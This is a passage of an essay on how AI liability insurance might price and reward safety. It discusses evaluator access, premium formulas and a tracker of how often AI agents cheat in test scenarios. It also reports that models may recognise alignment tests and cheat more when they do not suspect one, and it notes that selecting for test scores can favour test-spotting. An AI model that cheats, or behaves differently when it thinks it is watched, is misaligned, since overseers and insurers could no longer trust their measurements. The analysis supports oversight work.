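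Developers may respond to safety gains in a similar way. Robert Trager and co-authors model this in *Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research* (2022). Developers in such models compete on performance, and more capable systems are harder to keep safe. If a discovery makes safety easier to achieve, a developer can reduce its risk or build a more powerful system at the same risk. In a close race, it may choose more power. If its rivals do the same, some or all of the safety gain disappears, and total risk can even rise.

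That result is theoretical and depends on how much developers fear a disaster compared with losing the race. Insurance could weaken the effect if the premium rose with the risk. Suppose the developer in the example completes its safety project, then releases a more powerful model early, which raises the yearly chance of disaster back to 1% and its premium by $300 million. But for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, $300 million is about two days' sales, so an early release could easily be worth the higher premium.

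### What wins money for safety inside companies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who do responsible AI work. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Teams had too few staff, and product managers often left them time for only a superficial check. Leaders tended to push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even more trouble finding time and people for it.

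The review lists four things that helped practitioners win support: tools that make the work easier, arguments about long-term profit and reputation, demand from users, and regulation. In two of the studies, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly asked for it. This is direct evidence that customers can change what developers invest in, at least when they know what to ask for.

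Insurance is not among the four. This may only be because the studies end in August 2025, when few firms could buy dedicated AI insurance. Regulation seems to have had a more lasting influence. Privacy, which strong laws have protected for years, ranked first in all four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities.

Deng and colleagues also found that practitioners in many studies said arguments for safety based on profit were more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. Some companies used fairness tools mainly for publicity. A developer that invests in safety to please customers may likewise buy whatever looks best in a sales presentation.

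The review is limited as evidence about alignment. Most of its studies relied on interviews, and only two ran controlled experiments. The studies also mainly concern fairness, privacy and explanations of AI decisions. An engineer at a bank who checks a hiring tool for bias may face quite different pressures from a researcher who studies AI deception at Anthropic, which advertises its concern for safety.

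Two developers recently made arrangements with outside evaluators that come closer to detecting the hidden failures. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

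People with this kind of access might be able to judge whether a safety project had halved a risk, which the insurer in the example cannot tell. But insurers and customers have no role under the reported terms. Anthropic likens the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds.

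The two companies are investing in outside scrutiny without pressure from insurers. They may have wanted to reassure the public, influence future laws or satisfy their own employees. Insurance could still make the findings matter more if a bad report raised the developer's premium the following month.

### Could an insurer charge for bad behaviour?

Trout and colleagues propose a pricing formula that could take such findings into account. In simplified form:

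Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × adjustments) ÷ (1 – profit margin)

Severity is the cost of a failure, probability is the chance that a given task ends in one, and exposure is the number of tasks. The adjustments cover the system's design, the customer's industry and the risk of failures affecting many customers at once. Ordinary tests help estimate the probability. Red teaming, in which testers try to break the system, helps show how severe a failure could be.

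Suppose the retailer's agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, one in 50,000 goes seriously wrong, and each failure costs $5,000. Expected losses are $10,000 a year. With no adjustments and a 20% profit margin for the insurer, the annual premium is $12,500. A vendor that halved the failure rate, and could prove it, would cut the premium to $6,250.

Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports. Trout and colleagues want discounts for AI safeguards to depend on how well each one works. For example, some defences against hidden instructions offer a firm guarantee because they separate an agent's orders from the data it reads, while others only look for suspicious text, so a clever attacker can get past them.

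Little of this happens yet. The same report describes the risk from AI agents as largely unpriced. Munich Re uses a model's error rate to help set premiums, but that rewards accuracy, which customers already want. There is no public sign that any insurer gives discounts for models that are less likely to deceive their supervisors.

Measurements of how often AI agents cheat are becoming available. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports results from 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9%, and another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, in 62.8%.

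An insurer that set premiums by the size of the customer would miss these differences. Suppose the retailer's agent has 1,000 chances a year to cheat, and one cheat in a thousand leads to a $100,000 loss. The expected annual loss is $800 if the agent cheats 0.8% of the time and $50,900 if it cheats 50.9% of the time. A difference that large would be worth reflecting in the premium, which would give the retailer a financial reason to choose the more honest model.

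But the figures that link cheating to losses are invented, and nobody has good real ones. A retailer may lose nothing from a model that cheats often on test tasks, and may lose more from one that cheats rarely but does so when the stakes are highest. Gray Swan also sells security services, so an insurer would want somebody else to repeat the tests. The tracker is so new that buyers and insurers have hardly had time to use it.

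A more serious problem is that models may recognise the tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that such suspicion makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

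The 96% figure doesn't show how much suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour, but the resulting error in the insurance price could be large. For example, a model might cheat 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 5% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials, testers will measure a cheating rate of about 1.2%. If it never suspects a test in ordinary work, it will cheat 5% of the time there, and the insurer will charge less than a quarter of what it should.

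The insurer would also give the developer the same discount for making the model better at spotting tests as for making it more honest, because either change would lower the measured rate. A developer that keeps whichever version scores best may, even without intending to, select a model that is good at recognising tests.

Insurers could rely more on records of real work. Trout and colleagues suggest partnerships in which model providers share data on how customers use their agents, much as some motor insurers collect data from cars. For the retailer, the insurer could compare a random sample of refunds with the original complaints, without changing anything the agent sees. This would catch an agent that behaved well in tests but badly at work, if its bad decisions left a trace. It would reveal much less about the risk of a catastrophe that had never happened, and the insurer would still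 have to trust someone's estimate that the chance was 0.5% and not 1%.
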